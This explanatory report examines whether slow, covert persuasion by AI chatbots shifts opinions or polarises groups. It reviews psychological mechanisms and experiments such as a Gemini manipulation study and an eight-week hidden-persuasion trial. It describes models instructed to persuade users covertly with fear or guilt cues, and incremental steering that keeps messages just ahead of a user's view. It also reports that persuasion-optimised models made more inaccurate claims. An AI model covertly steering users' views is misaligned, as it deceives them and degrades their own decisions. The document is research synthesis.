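# Gradual covert persuasion by AI systems and its effect on polarisation

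## What covert persuasion and polarisation mean, and how each is measured

Covert persuasion is influence on a person's views without that person being told its aim, direction or source. The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They answer questions, summarise news, suggest wording and rank posts, and each task involves choosing what to put first and what to leave out. Researchers in computer science, political science and philosophy study whether these choices shift opinion, and whether the shifts move political groups further apart (polarisation) or closer together (depolarisation).

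Suppose a city plans to charge cars for entering its centre, and a resident asks a chatbot for a neutral summary of the plan. The reply has three sentences on faster buses and cleaner air, but only half a sentence, near the end, on what low-paid drivers will pay. The next week the resident asks about bus lanes, then about parking permits, and those replies are slanted the same way. A fact-checker would find no errors in any of the replies. The resident may still come to favour the charge somewhat more without having read anything that looked like an argument for it.

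### Persuasion, manipulation and framing

"Persuasion" has a narrow and a wide sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it to cover rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. The wide sense suits the road-charge summary better, because the resident could inspect each reason in the summary but not how those reasons were selected.

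El-Sayed and colleagues set three conditions for calling an AI output manipulative. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. And it must be likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. They admit that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to draw in practice, as when a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same pitch. The road-charge summary is also a hard case. Whether it meets the second condition depends on whether a lopsided choice of true facts counts as misrepresentation, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

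What the summary does is more exactly called framing. It changes how a reader judges an issue by what it stresses, omits or names, without necessarily stating anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) uses a surgeon as its example. Some evidence suggests that patients more often choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than that 10% die, though the two figures mean the same thing.

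A little arithmetic shows how a frame can move a view while leaving every belief alone. Suppose the resident would rate the charge 80 out of 100 on its benefits alone and 20 on its costs alone, and forms an overall view by weighting the two:

overall view = w × 80 + (1 − w) × 20

With equal weights (w = 0.5) the overall view is 50. If the summary's emphasis raises the weight on benefits to 0.6, the view becomes 56. The resident has learned nothing new about the charge and believes nothing false about it. (Real opinions are messier than a weighted average, and a frame can also work by bringing up a consideration the reader had never thought of.)

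Defenders of nudges, which are subtle and deliberate steers towards a better choice, point out that some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to give one of the two figures first, and any summary involves similar choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into each other, but this does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. The reply seems right about blame, but the resident's opinion moves just as far whether or not somebody wrote the tilt into the system.

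### What can be covert

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. When applying this definition, it helps to specify what the person is unaware of.

In covert persuasion, the hidden part may be the aim, the direction or the source. The aim is hidden when a resident thinks a chatbot is there to inform, but the company running it has instructed it to build support for a road charge. The direction is hidden when someone knows that software ranks their social media feed to influence what they do, but doesn't know that this week's ranking favours one side of the road-charge dispute. The source is hidden when a commenter in a neighbourhood forum argues openly for the charge and nobody knows that a language model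 wrote the comment. Disclosing one of these does not necessarily disclose the others, since a label reading "AI assistant" reveals the source but not the aim or direction.

Covertness is also separate from manipulation, although Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence in an influential philosophical account. A teenager nagging for a phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants, yet most people would call both manipulative. Some philosophers respond that the manipulator's intent must be hidden even when the influence is obvious, but the teenager's intent is obvious too. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define its terms, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that fails in cases like guilt trips.

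An AI system may persuade people without anyone intending it to, although all of the above assumes a persuader. A model can pick up a latent bias from its training that nobody asked for, and its users will still be exposed to it. For this reason, *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Its clearest case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 was checking the company's LaMDA model for discriminatory language and became convinced that it was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of that.

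Carroll and colleagues describe two ways training could produce manipulative behaviour that the designers did not plan. A model can learn it by imitating human text, which contains plenty of manipulation. A system trained on approval, clicks or viewing time can also learn to steer people because doing so raises its score. This second kind of training at least rewards influence on the user, whereas a model that only imitates text may have no goal at all. Definitions of manipulation that require intent would exclude a slant that a model only picked up from human text. Such a slant still counts as covert persuasion, because the user does not know which way the answers lean.

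### Measuring a change of opinion

Researchers usually measure persuasion on a scale from 0 (complete opposition to a policy) to 100 (complete support). Participants mark their position, read something or talk to a chatbot, then mark their position again. The raw difference is a poor measure of influence because answers can also change when people think harder the second time or guess what the researcher wants. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to a treatment or control group and compare the changes. If the chatbot group moves from 50 to 58 while the control group moves from 50 to 53, the estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the treatment.

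Simon reports that in one very large experiment by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, people who discussed political topics with language models moved about 10 points relative to a control group. A 10-point shift could take a person from 45 to 55, which is a change from mild opposition to mild support, or from 15 to 25, which is still firm opposition. An average of 10 could also mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a third of the participants moved by 30 and the rest did not move.

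Studies use different scales, so to make results comparable, researchers often divide the shift in people's answers by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers spread around the average. A 5-point shift is an effect of 0.2 SD on a question where the SD is 25, but 0.5 SD on a question where most people agree and the SD is 10. This matters for research on polarisation because the same shift looks smaller in a more divided population.

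*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows how an experiment's design affects what it measures. The team, at Google DeepMind, tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group talked, for at least five exchanges, to a model with a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. The second talked to a model with the same sort of covert goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. The control group read information cards that were also slanted. Comparing the other groups with the control group therefore measures the effect of a slanted conversation relative to slanted reading, rather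 than the effect of slant itself.

In each domain, the study measured two behavioural outcomes (agreeing in principle to a step such as signing a petition, and committing money) and two belief outcomes. Participants who started out neutral or on the model's side could strengthen their belief, for example by moving from 60 to 90. Those who started on the other side could flip by crossing the midpoint of 50. The results are odds ratios, which differ from ratios of the number of people affected. If 20 of every 100 card readers flip and 40 of every 100 chatbot users do, the odds are 0.25 (20 to 80) and 0.67 (40 to 60). The odds ratio is then about 2.7, although only twice as many people flipped. The cut-off at 50 also loses information, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a much larger move from 10 to 45 does not.

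On public policy, both versions of the chatbot strengthened beliefs more often than the cards did, and Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of responses from the version instructed to use them and in 8.8% of responses from the other, so the extra appeals to fear and guilt had no detectable additional effect on beliefs about that topic. In finance, however, the manipulative version strengthened more beliefs than the restrained one, and in health the restrained version did worse than the cards. The experiments cannot show how much the secrecy contributed, since no group talked to a chatbot that announced its goal.

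### Measuring division

Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on a question, or the spread of positions across a whole population. The two measures can give different results. The political scientist Nolan McCarty notes that the gap between American Democrats and Republicans on whether immigrants strengthen the country grew from 2 points in 1994 to 42 points in 2017. One reasonable explanation is sorting, in which people move to the party that already matches their opinion. Sorting can widen the gap between parties even if nobody changes their view and the spread across the population stays the same.

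Affective polarisation is dislike of the other political side. Surveys commonly measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. If a friendly conversation raises their rating of the other party to 40, the gap falls to 40, though they may not have changed their mind about any policy. Two parties may also converge on a policy such as road charges and still dislike each other as much as before.

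An average shift does not show any of this. Suppose a town has two equal-sized camps, one at 30 on the road charge and one at 70, and everyone holds exactly their camp's position. An AI system then pushes each person by 5 points.

| Push | Lower camp | Upper camp | Gap | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone up by 5 | 35 | 75 | 40 | 55 | 20 |
| Each camp outward by 5 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
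| Each camp inward by 5 | 35 | 65 | 30 | 50 | 15 |

Pushing everyone upward changes the town's average opinion but not how divided it is. Pushing the camps outward widens the gap between them by a quarter without moving the average. Pushing them inward doesn't move the average either, so an experiment that reported only the average would show no effect in both cases. Researchers often score movement towards whichever side the system favoured for that participant, but that score is 5 in all three cases. To tell division from convergence, a study has to report the shifts separately by where people started. Akbulut and colleagues partly do this by separating strengthened beliefs from flipped ones.

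In a real town, people within a camp differ, which makes the overall spread change less than the gap does. People also respond differently to the same text. If supporters readily accept the tilted summary and move up by 8, while opponents partly discount it and move up by 2, the camps end at 32 and 78 and the gap grows from 40 to 46. People also talk to each other afterwards, which the table leaves out.

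Whether a group divides therefore depends on the direction each person moves relative to their starting view. A chatbot that tilts every summary towards the charge, and moves all its readers equally, shifts the town's average view but leaves the camps 40 points apart. It can widen that gap without favouring either side if it instead tilts its summaries towards what each resident already thinks.

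## How small steps could add up, and what limits them

One slightly slanted summary of a road charge might shift a reader's view by a point or two on a 100-point scale, which is too little to matter unless later slanted summaries add to it. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a series of small steps might succeed where one large step fails. Most of these ideas are decades older than chatbots, and some have replicated much better than others.

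### The range of positions a person will consider

Social judgement theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, divides the positions on an issue into those a person accepts, those they reject and those they are non-committal about. Messages in the rejected zone tend to fail. The theory's explanation is that people perceive an extreme message as even further from their own view than it is (Huang, Fink and Cai, 2021, *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*). A message very close to the person's view also changes little, because it proposes hardly any change. In the mathematical version of the theory in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014), messages in the non-committal zone persuade most.

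Bounded-confidence models apply this idea to whole simulated populations. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues introduced one in 2000 to study farmers deciding whether to use less fertiliser and pesticide in return for payments, according to *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015). In this model, two people move part of the way towards each other if their opinions differ by less than a threshold, and otherwise have no effect on each other. In a related model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, each person moves to the average of all the opinions within a set range of their own. If the range is narrow, the population splits into separate camps, as *Cross-Issue Solidarity and Truth Convergence in Opinion Dynamics* (2017) notes.

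Suppose the resident from the road-charge example stands at 50, ignores any message more than 15 points away and moves a fifth of the way towards any closer one. These numbers are only illustrative. A message at 80 has no effect, however often the resident sees it. A message at 60 moves the resident to 52, and one at 62 then moves them to 54. If the sender keeps each message 10 points ahead, the resident moves 2 points each time and reaches 80 after 15 messages.

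If the sender instead kept repeating the message at 60, the steps would shrink from 2 points to 1.6 and then 1.28, and the resident would never pass 60. To keep the steps from shrinking, the sender has to know roughly where the person stands and keep the message ahead of them. A chatbot with a fixed slant doesn't do this, though one that remembers a user's earlier conversations might be able to.

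The advantage of small steps in this example comes entirely from the 15-point cut-off, and the evidence for such a cut-off is weak. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2014), in *Is there negative social influence?*, showed participants the opinion of one other person on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured how far they moved. The further apart the two opinions were, the further people moved, roughly in proportion. Huang and colleagues, in an experiment with 448 people, found most support for a rule between these two, in which people give a message less weight the more distant it feels but don't ignore it outright:

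new view = (w₀ × old view + w × d × message) / (w₀ + w × d)

Here w₀ is the weight of the old view, w is the weight of the message, and d is a discount that falls from 1 towards 0 as the message feels more distant. The table shows how far each rule would move someone who starts at 50. The last row uses w₀ = 4, w = 1 and d = e^(−distance/20), all chosen for illustration.

| Rule | Message at 60 | Message at 80 | Message at 100 |
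|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the gap, up to 15 points away | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A fifth of any gap | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Weight fades with distance | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Small steps are necessary only under the cut-off rule. If people instead move a fifth of the way towards any message, however far it is from their own view, the boldest message works best and a gradual campaign is just slower. A persuader might still prefer small steps because people are less likely to notice them.

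*Opinion dynamics*, a 2025 review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, describes the experimental support for bounded confidence as mixed. Studies of factual questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, suggest a more complicated pattern. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) models people as rejecting another person's answer, compromising or adopting it, depending on how confident each of them is and how far apart their answers are.

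The range of messages a person will accept could also change as messages arrive. In *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds* (2023), two simulated people can influence each other only if their opinions are close enough. The allowed gap widens each time they succeed and narrows each time they fail, so a series of easy steps would make a larger one possible later. *Bounded confidence model* (2011) similarly assumes that a person takes in a message only if it is close enough to messages they took in before. Both are assumptions in simulations rather than findings about people. An experiment by Edward Fink and colleagues in 1983 points to the opposite tactic, starting with an extreme message. Hearing the extreme message first made a moderate one seem less distant, and the pair changed beliefs more in that order than in the reverse.

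### Agreeing to something small first

The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a request so small that most people agree, then follows it with the request the persuader cares about. In one of two experiments in *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966), householders who had first agreed to something minor, such as displaying a small road-safety sign, later became more willing to put a large sign on their lawn. Different people made the two requests, so the effect was not just a wish to please the same visitor. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. Daryl Bem soon developed this into self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour.

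The foot-in-the-door technique has not held up well. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports repeats of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it worked in neither country. The paper also notes that meta-analyses, which pool many studies, tend to find small effects, and that nobody has found an effect as large as the original.

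Even if agreeing to a small request reliably made people more likely to agree to a larger one, that would be better evidence of compliance than of a change in opinion. A chatbot might get a resident to accept a mildly favourable sentence about a road charge and later suggest signing a petition for it. The resident might sign because they had accepted the sentence, without having changed their view of the charge much.

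### Believing what one has heard before

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before. This is called the illusory truth effect, and Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported it in 1977. In three sessions, they asked participants to judge plausible statements, some true and some false (for example, that the capybara is the largest marsupial), and they repeated some of the statements in every session. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, whether or not the statements were true. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

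This mechanism has by far the strongest experimental evidence of those described here. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found an effect of about 0.37 SD after correcting for small studies tending to report large effects. The effect was 0.41 SD for ordinary statements but only 0.17 SD for headlines. It was 0.10 SD when people had to judge whether each statement was true the first time they saw it, compared with 0.47 SD when they read passively. Someone skimming a chatbot's summary is probably closer to the passive readers.

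Chatbots seldom repeat themselves word for word, so it matters whether repeating a claim in different words also increases belief in it. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact and reworded repeats, though only 16 of their 366 results came from reworded statements. People also don't seem to need to agree with a claim for repetition to affect them. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, the effect appeared in people who accept the scientific evidence on climate change. Repetition could therefore make a claim more believable even when it lies outside the positions a person would normally consider.

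The gains from repetition shrink quickly, however. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), 57 people saw trivia statements up to 27 times and, a week later, rated how true each one seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, and statements seen once averaged 4.26. Nine showings raised the average to 4.78, and the next eighteen added only 0.09.

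Repetition can also backfire when it looks like persuasion. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback that repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times within one newspaper interview. Familiarity made the claim more believable, but readers also noticed the repetition, trusted the speaker less and resisted. The repetition would be harder to notice if a chatbot worked the same claim into answers about buses, parking and air quality over several weeks. Covertness might therefore reduce this resistance, though no study cited here has tested that.

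People may also come to believe a claim without changing their opinion. A resident may accept that a congestion charge will speed up buses and still think it unfair to low-paid drivers. Repetition appears to make statements of opinion seem truer, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, but most studies use trivia.

### Persuading oneself by stating a view

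People can also change their own minds by arguing for a position. In 1954 experiments by Irving Janis and Bert King, participants who had to argue a position aloud tended to change their opinions more than those who only listened. One explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), which holds that acting against one's own attitude is uncomfortable and that changing the attitude relieves the discomfort. Later researchers predicted a larger change when people felt free to refuse, because they could not blame the experimenter for what they had written.

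Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories write essays. Some wrote in favour of a policy they opposed after being reminded that they could refuse, some were simply told to write in favour of it, and some wrote a neutral essay. Attitudes towards the policy rose by 1.00 point in the free-choice group, 0.97 in the instructed group and 0.47 in the neutral group. Writing in favour of the policy therefore raised attitudes by about 0.3 SD more than writing a neutral essay, but freedom of choice made no detectable difference. The earlier study they modelled theirs on had ten people per group and reported an effect of 2.4 SD.

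The result casts doubt on the standard explanation more than on self-persuasion. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, agrees that the result does not disprove dissonance theory, since the team tested the theory in only one way. The team measured attitudes right after the essay, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasts.

Self-persuasion is relevant to AI because an assistant can supply words that a person then presents as their own. A resident who accepts a suggested sentence praising the road charge has, in a weak sense, argued for it. But accepting a sentence takes far less thought than writing an essay. Experiments on writing assistants, described later, provide more direct evidence.

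### What groups add

Discussion often moves a group whose members already lean one way further in that direction, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed this in 1969 with French students, whose favourable view of Charles de Gaulle and unfavourable view of Americans both became stronger after they talked. The effect can widen a division between two groups if each group talks mainly among itself.

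One explanation is that the group knows more arguments for one side than the other. Suppose five residents favour the road charge. Each knows three arguments for it that the others haven't heard, and all five know the same single argument against it. When they share their arguments, each hears twelve new ones in favour and none against. All five can reasonably become more confident, although nobody has pressured anyone. Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache showed in 2013 (in work discussed by Starnini and colleagues) that this process can split a population into two camps if people mostly talk to others who already agree with them, even when nobody moves away from a view they dislike.

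An AI system could affect group discussion through what it leaves out. A slanted summary does less damage if a neighbour who read something else brings up the missing point. If the whole street has used the same chatbot, and every summary played down the cost to low-paid drivers, the neighbours are less likely to correct each other. The effect on their discussion would then be larger than the small shifts in individual views suggest.

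Another explanation is social comparison. People want to hold the view their group admires, perhaps a little more firmly than average, so when they learn that others are more committed than they had assumed, they become more committed too. This requires no new arguments, only information about where others stand. Software can distort that information by showing some opinions more often than others. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both explanations, with larger effects for arguments.

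Many models of polarisation also assume backlash, in which people move away from views that are very distant from their own or that come from someone they dislike. If that happened reliably, a feed could drive two camps apart just by showing each the other's most extreme members. Takács and colleagues tested for backlash in experiments, one of which made participants dislike the other person for reasons unrelated to the opinion in question. They found no shift away from the source, whether its views were distant or participants disliked it. They also point out that in some older studies used as evidence for backlash, participants had seen extreme members of their own group as well as opponents, so they may have been moving towards their own side rather than away from the other.

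These were brief anonymous exchanges in a laboratory, and a hated politician might provoke a different response. Still, backlash looks like the least well supported of the three group mechanisms. Takács and colleagues did confirm that people like those who hold similar opinions. That preference can keep camps apart because people choose like-minded company, even if contact with opponents would draw them together.

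### Decay, opposing messages and rare exposure

The 2-point steps in the earlier example assumed that the resident forgot nothing between messages. Suppose instead that a share r of the total displacement survives until the next step, and that each step adds e points:

new displacement = r × old displacement + e

With e = 2 and r = 0.9, the displacement is 2 points after one step, 3.8 after two and 5.42 after three. It reaches about 13 after ten steps and 17.6 after twenty. It levels off at e/(1 − r), here 20 points, because the loss between steps then equals the gain from a new one. The resident who started at 50 would level off at 70, however long the messages continued.

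It is hard to choose a realistic value for r, the share of a shift that survives until the next nudge. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion from a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If 40% survives a month and the same proportion fades each week, about 81% survives each week, and the combined effect of weekly nudges levels off at about five times the effect of one. This ceiling would be very different if the nudges came more or less often.

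| Time between nudges | Share surviving to the next nudge | Ceiling, as a multiple of one nudge |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 0.97 | about 34 |
| A week | 0.81 | about 5 |
| A month | 0.40 | about 1.7 |

These calculations are illustrations rather than forecasts, because none of the studies above tested their assumptions for covert AI influence. The retention figure comes from conversations that lasted about nine minutes on average, in which the model openly argued for a position. A shift from one slanted half-sentence might fade faster or slower. The formula also assumes that the thirtieth nudge adds as much as the first, which the repetition experiments give some reason to doubt.

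The assumption of steady decay matters most. A single measurement after one month is consistent with a shift that keeps fading by 19% a week, but also with one that loses 60% in the first few days and then stops fading. In the second case, 40% of each nudge's effect would be permanent. After a year of weekly nudges, the total shift would equal the effect of about 21 nudges rather than five, and it would still be growing. Distinguishing the two cases would take repeated measurements of the same people over several months.

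Opposing messages lower the ceiling further. If something else pushes the resident back by c points per step, the displacement levels off at (e − c)/(1 − r). With e = 2, c = 1.5 and r = 0.9, that is 5 points instead of 20, and if c equals e, there is no displacement. In an ordinary political dispute, newspapers, campaigners and friends all push back. They may do so less against a covert slant, because opponents of the charge do not see what a chatbot tells someone in private and so cannot answer it as they would a public leaflet.

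The chatbot may also move towards the user's position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues studied 266 people discussing controversial topics, most of them with a chatbot that began on the opposite side. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's answers moved considerably towards the user's position. A model that shifts like this cannot stay 10 points ahead of the user, so the steps shrink as the conversation goes on. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues instructed to persuade did change people's opinions, and many of these models did so by around 10 points on average. A tendency to agree with the user may therefore limit an ordinary chatbot more than one with firm instructions to persuade.

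Finally, most people seldom ask a chatbot about any particular policy. Suppose one resident in twenty asks something related to the road charge every week, the rest never ask, and each answer moves the person who asked by 1 point. Those who ask level off about 5 points higher, but the town's average rises by only a quarter of a point. A shift that small could decide a very close referendum if many of those who ask started near the midpoint, but it would hardly matter in a lopsided one.

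## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion compared with one open conversation

Most experiments on AI persuasion have people talk with a chatbot that openly argues for one side, then measure how far their views move after a few minutes. This is very different from slow, hidden influence. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared the two in one field trial and found that a single open conversation moved people's views about ten times as far as eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly. Researchers know much more about open persuasion, and the reasons it works also suggest why hidden persuasion might not.

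### What one open conversation can do

Hackenburg and colleagues, whose retention figures appeared in the decay calculations above, ran what they believe is the largest study of AI persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated a political statement before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The model was told to persuade the participant of a set position on one of 707 issues, and the positions were balanced between left and right. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven.

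Participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among those who initially opposed that position, the figure was 15.2 points. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimates were 15.9 points for all participants and 26.1 for initial opponents. An opponent who began at 30 and moved 26.1 points would end at about 56, on the model's side of the question.

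Participants who only read a 200-word persuasive message, which they could not question or reply to, showed about two-thirds of the full effect of a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved participants 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, the message moved them 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 points more. The effect of text alone matters for AI summaries in search engines and news apps, but these messages argued for one position throughout, unlike a slightly tilted summary.

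In late 2025 the journal *Nature* published experiments from three election campaigns. In the US, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump produced a shift of a little over 2 points. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about 10 points, Smithsonian Magazine reports. About one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they intended to vote, compared with about one in 25 in the US, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned that people may not vote the way they say they intend to.

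The American effect may have been smaller partly because voters had already heard a great deal about both candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which messages about less familiar candidates persuaded voters more. If so, a chatbot would sway voters more on a local road charge than in a presidential race.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. It beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. After 43 of the debaters had spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have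 written in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind.

Conversations can also change what people do. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something non-political, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But the contest paper notes earlier findings that a chatbot's effects on opinions and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of facts do less to produce political action.

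These shifts fade, though apparently not at a constant rate. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) after five to ten months. Only about 0.1 points would have remained after five months if the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, compared with about 5 if it had stopped shrinking after the first month. The actual pattern is probably somewhere in between, although the figures come from different models and participants. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered a new choice about four and a half months later.

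### Why a pile of facts persuades

The leading explanation for these results is that AI systems supply a lot of relevant information very quickly. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens, asks questions and trades personal stories, also did worse.

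The researchers also counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could verify. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between the study's conditions. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, even when the model had information about the person's starting view and their reasons for it. This is some evidence that a chatbot's influence doesn't come mainly from information about its users.

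The contest with human experts tested the explanation more directly. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

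This restriction changed other things too. Participants said they had learned less and that the arguments were weaker. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, although those ratings fell only about half as much. The results also do not show why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade people a little more, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims.

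The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 19-model study, 81% of claims were rated accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Training some models to choose the most persuasive reply raised their persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive, but its accuracy fell by about 12.5 percentage points.

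In a further test, when the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the source of the persuasion. They still mislead, because people seem bad at spotting them. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied.

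If this explanation is right, covert persuasion is at a disadvantage because it has room for fewer claims. A chatbot that openly defends a road charge can make 25 claims about buses, air quality and traffic in nine minutes. One that hides its persuasion in an answer about parking permits can fit in perhaps one or two. At 0.3 points per claim, two claims would have an effect of about half a point. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing whole conversations, not from adding claims one at a time, but it suggests that hidden persuasion would need many occasions to match the effect of one open conversation.

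### The eight-week trial

Kalla tested whether eight weeks of hidden persuasion could match one open conversation. He registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking comparison afterwards, and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the user's initial view without saying that it was doing so. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

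| Group | Chatbot during the trial | Open conversation afterwards | Shift in attitude | Shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion | Argued covertly when the policy came up | No | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| Open persuasion | Unmodified | Yes | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |
| Comparison | Unmodified | No | – | – |

On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, the hidden chatbot's effect would be 0.85 of a point and the open conversation's effect would be 9 points, which is close to the average in the large UK study. The open conversation's effect makes the comparison more convincing because it shows that participants could change their minds about this policy and that the survey could detect the change.

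The hidden chatbot's estimated effect of 0.034 SD is hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equal in size and everyone finished, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.09 SD either way, or less after adjusting for people's starting views. The true effect could therefore be zero or as high as 0.12 SD, which is still only a third of the effect of the open conversation. The trial is good evidence against a large effect from this kind of hidden persuasion, but much weaker evidence that the effect is exactly zero.

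The timing somewhat favours the open conversation, but fading alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade if the final survey followed soon afterwards, whereas any effect the hidden chatbot had in the first week had almost two months to wear off. If 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, as in the UK study, it would be about 0.14 SD, still four times the hidden chatbot's effect.

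The chatbot could argue only when the user raised the subject, so the tiny average shift of 0.034 SD could have come about in two ways. Perhaps one user in ten mentioned the policy, and those users moved by 0.34 SD, nearly as far as in an open conversation. Or perhaps everyone mentioned it and hardly anyone moved.

In the first case, the hidden arguments work well but people rarely see them. That would be less reassuring about a chatbot that steers conversations towards its subject, or about a topic that people ask about every day. In the second case, the arguments are weak. The average is the right figure for judging the risk from an ordinary assistant that waits for its subject to come up, because it includes all the people who never asked about that subject. The average could be far too low for judging how a single hidden argument affects the person who reads it.

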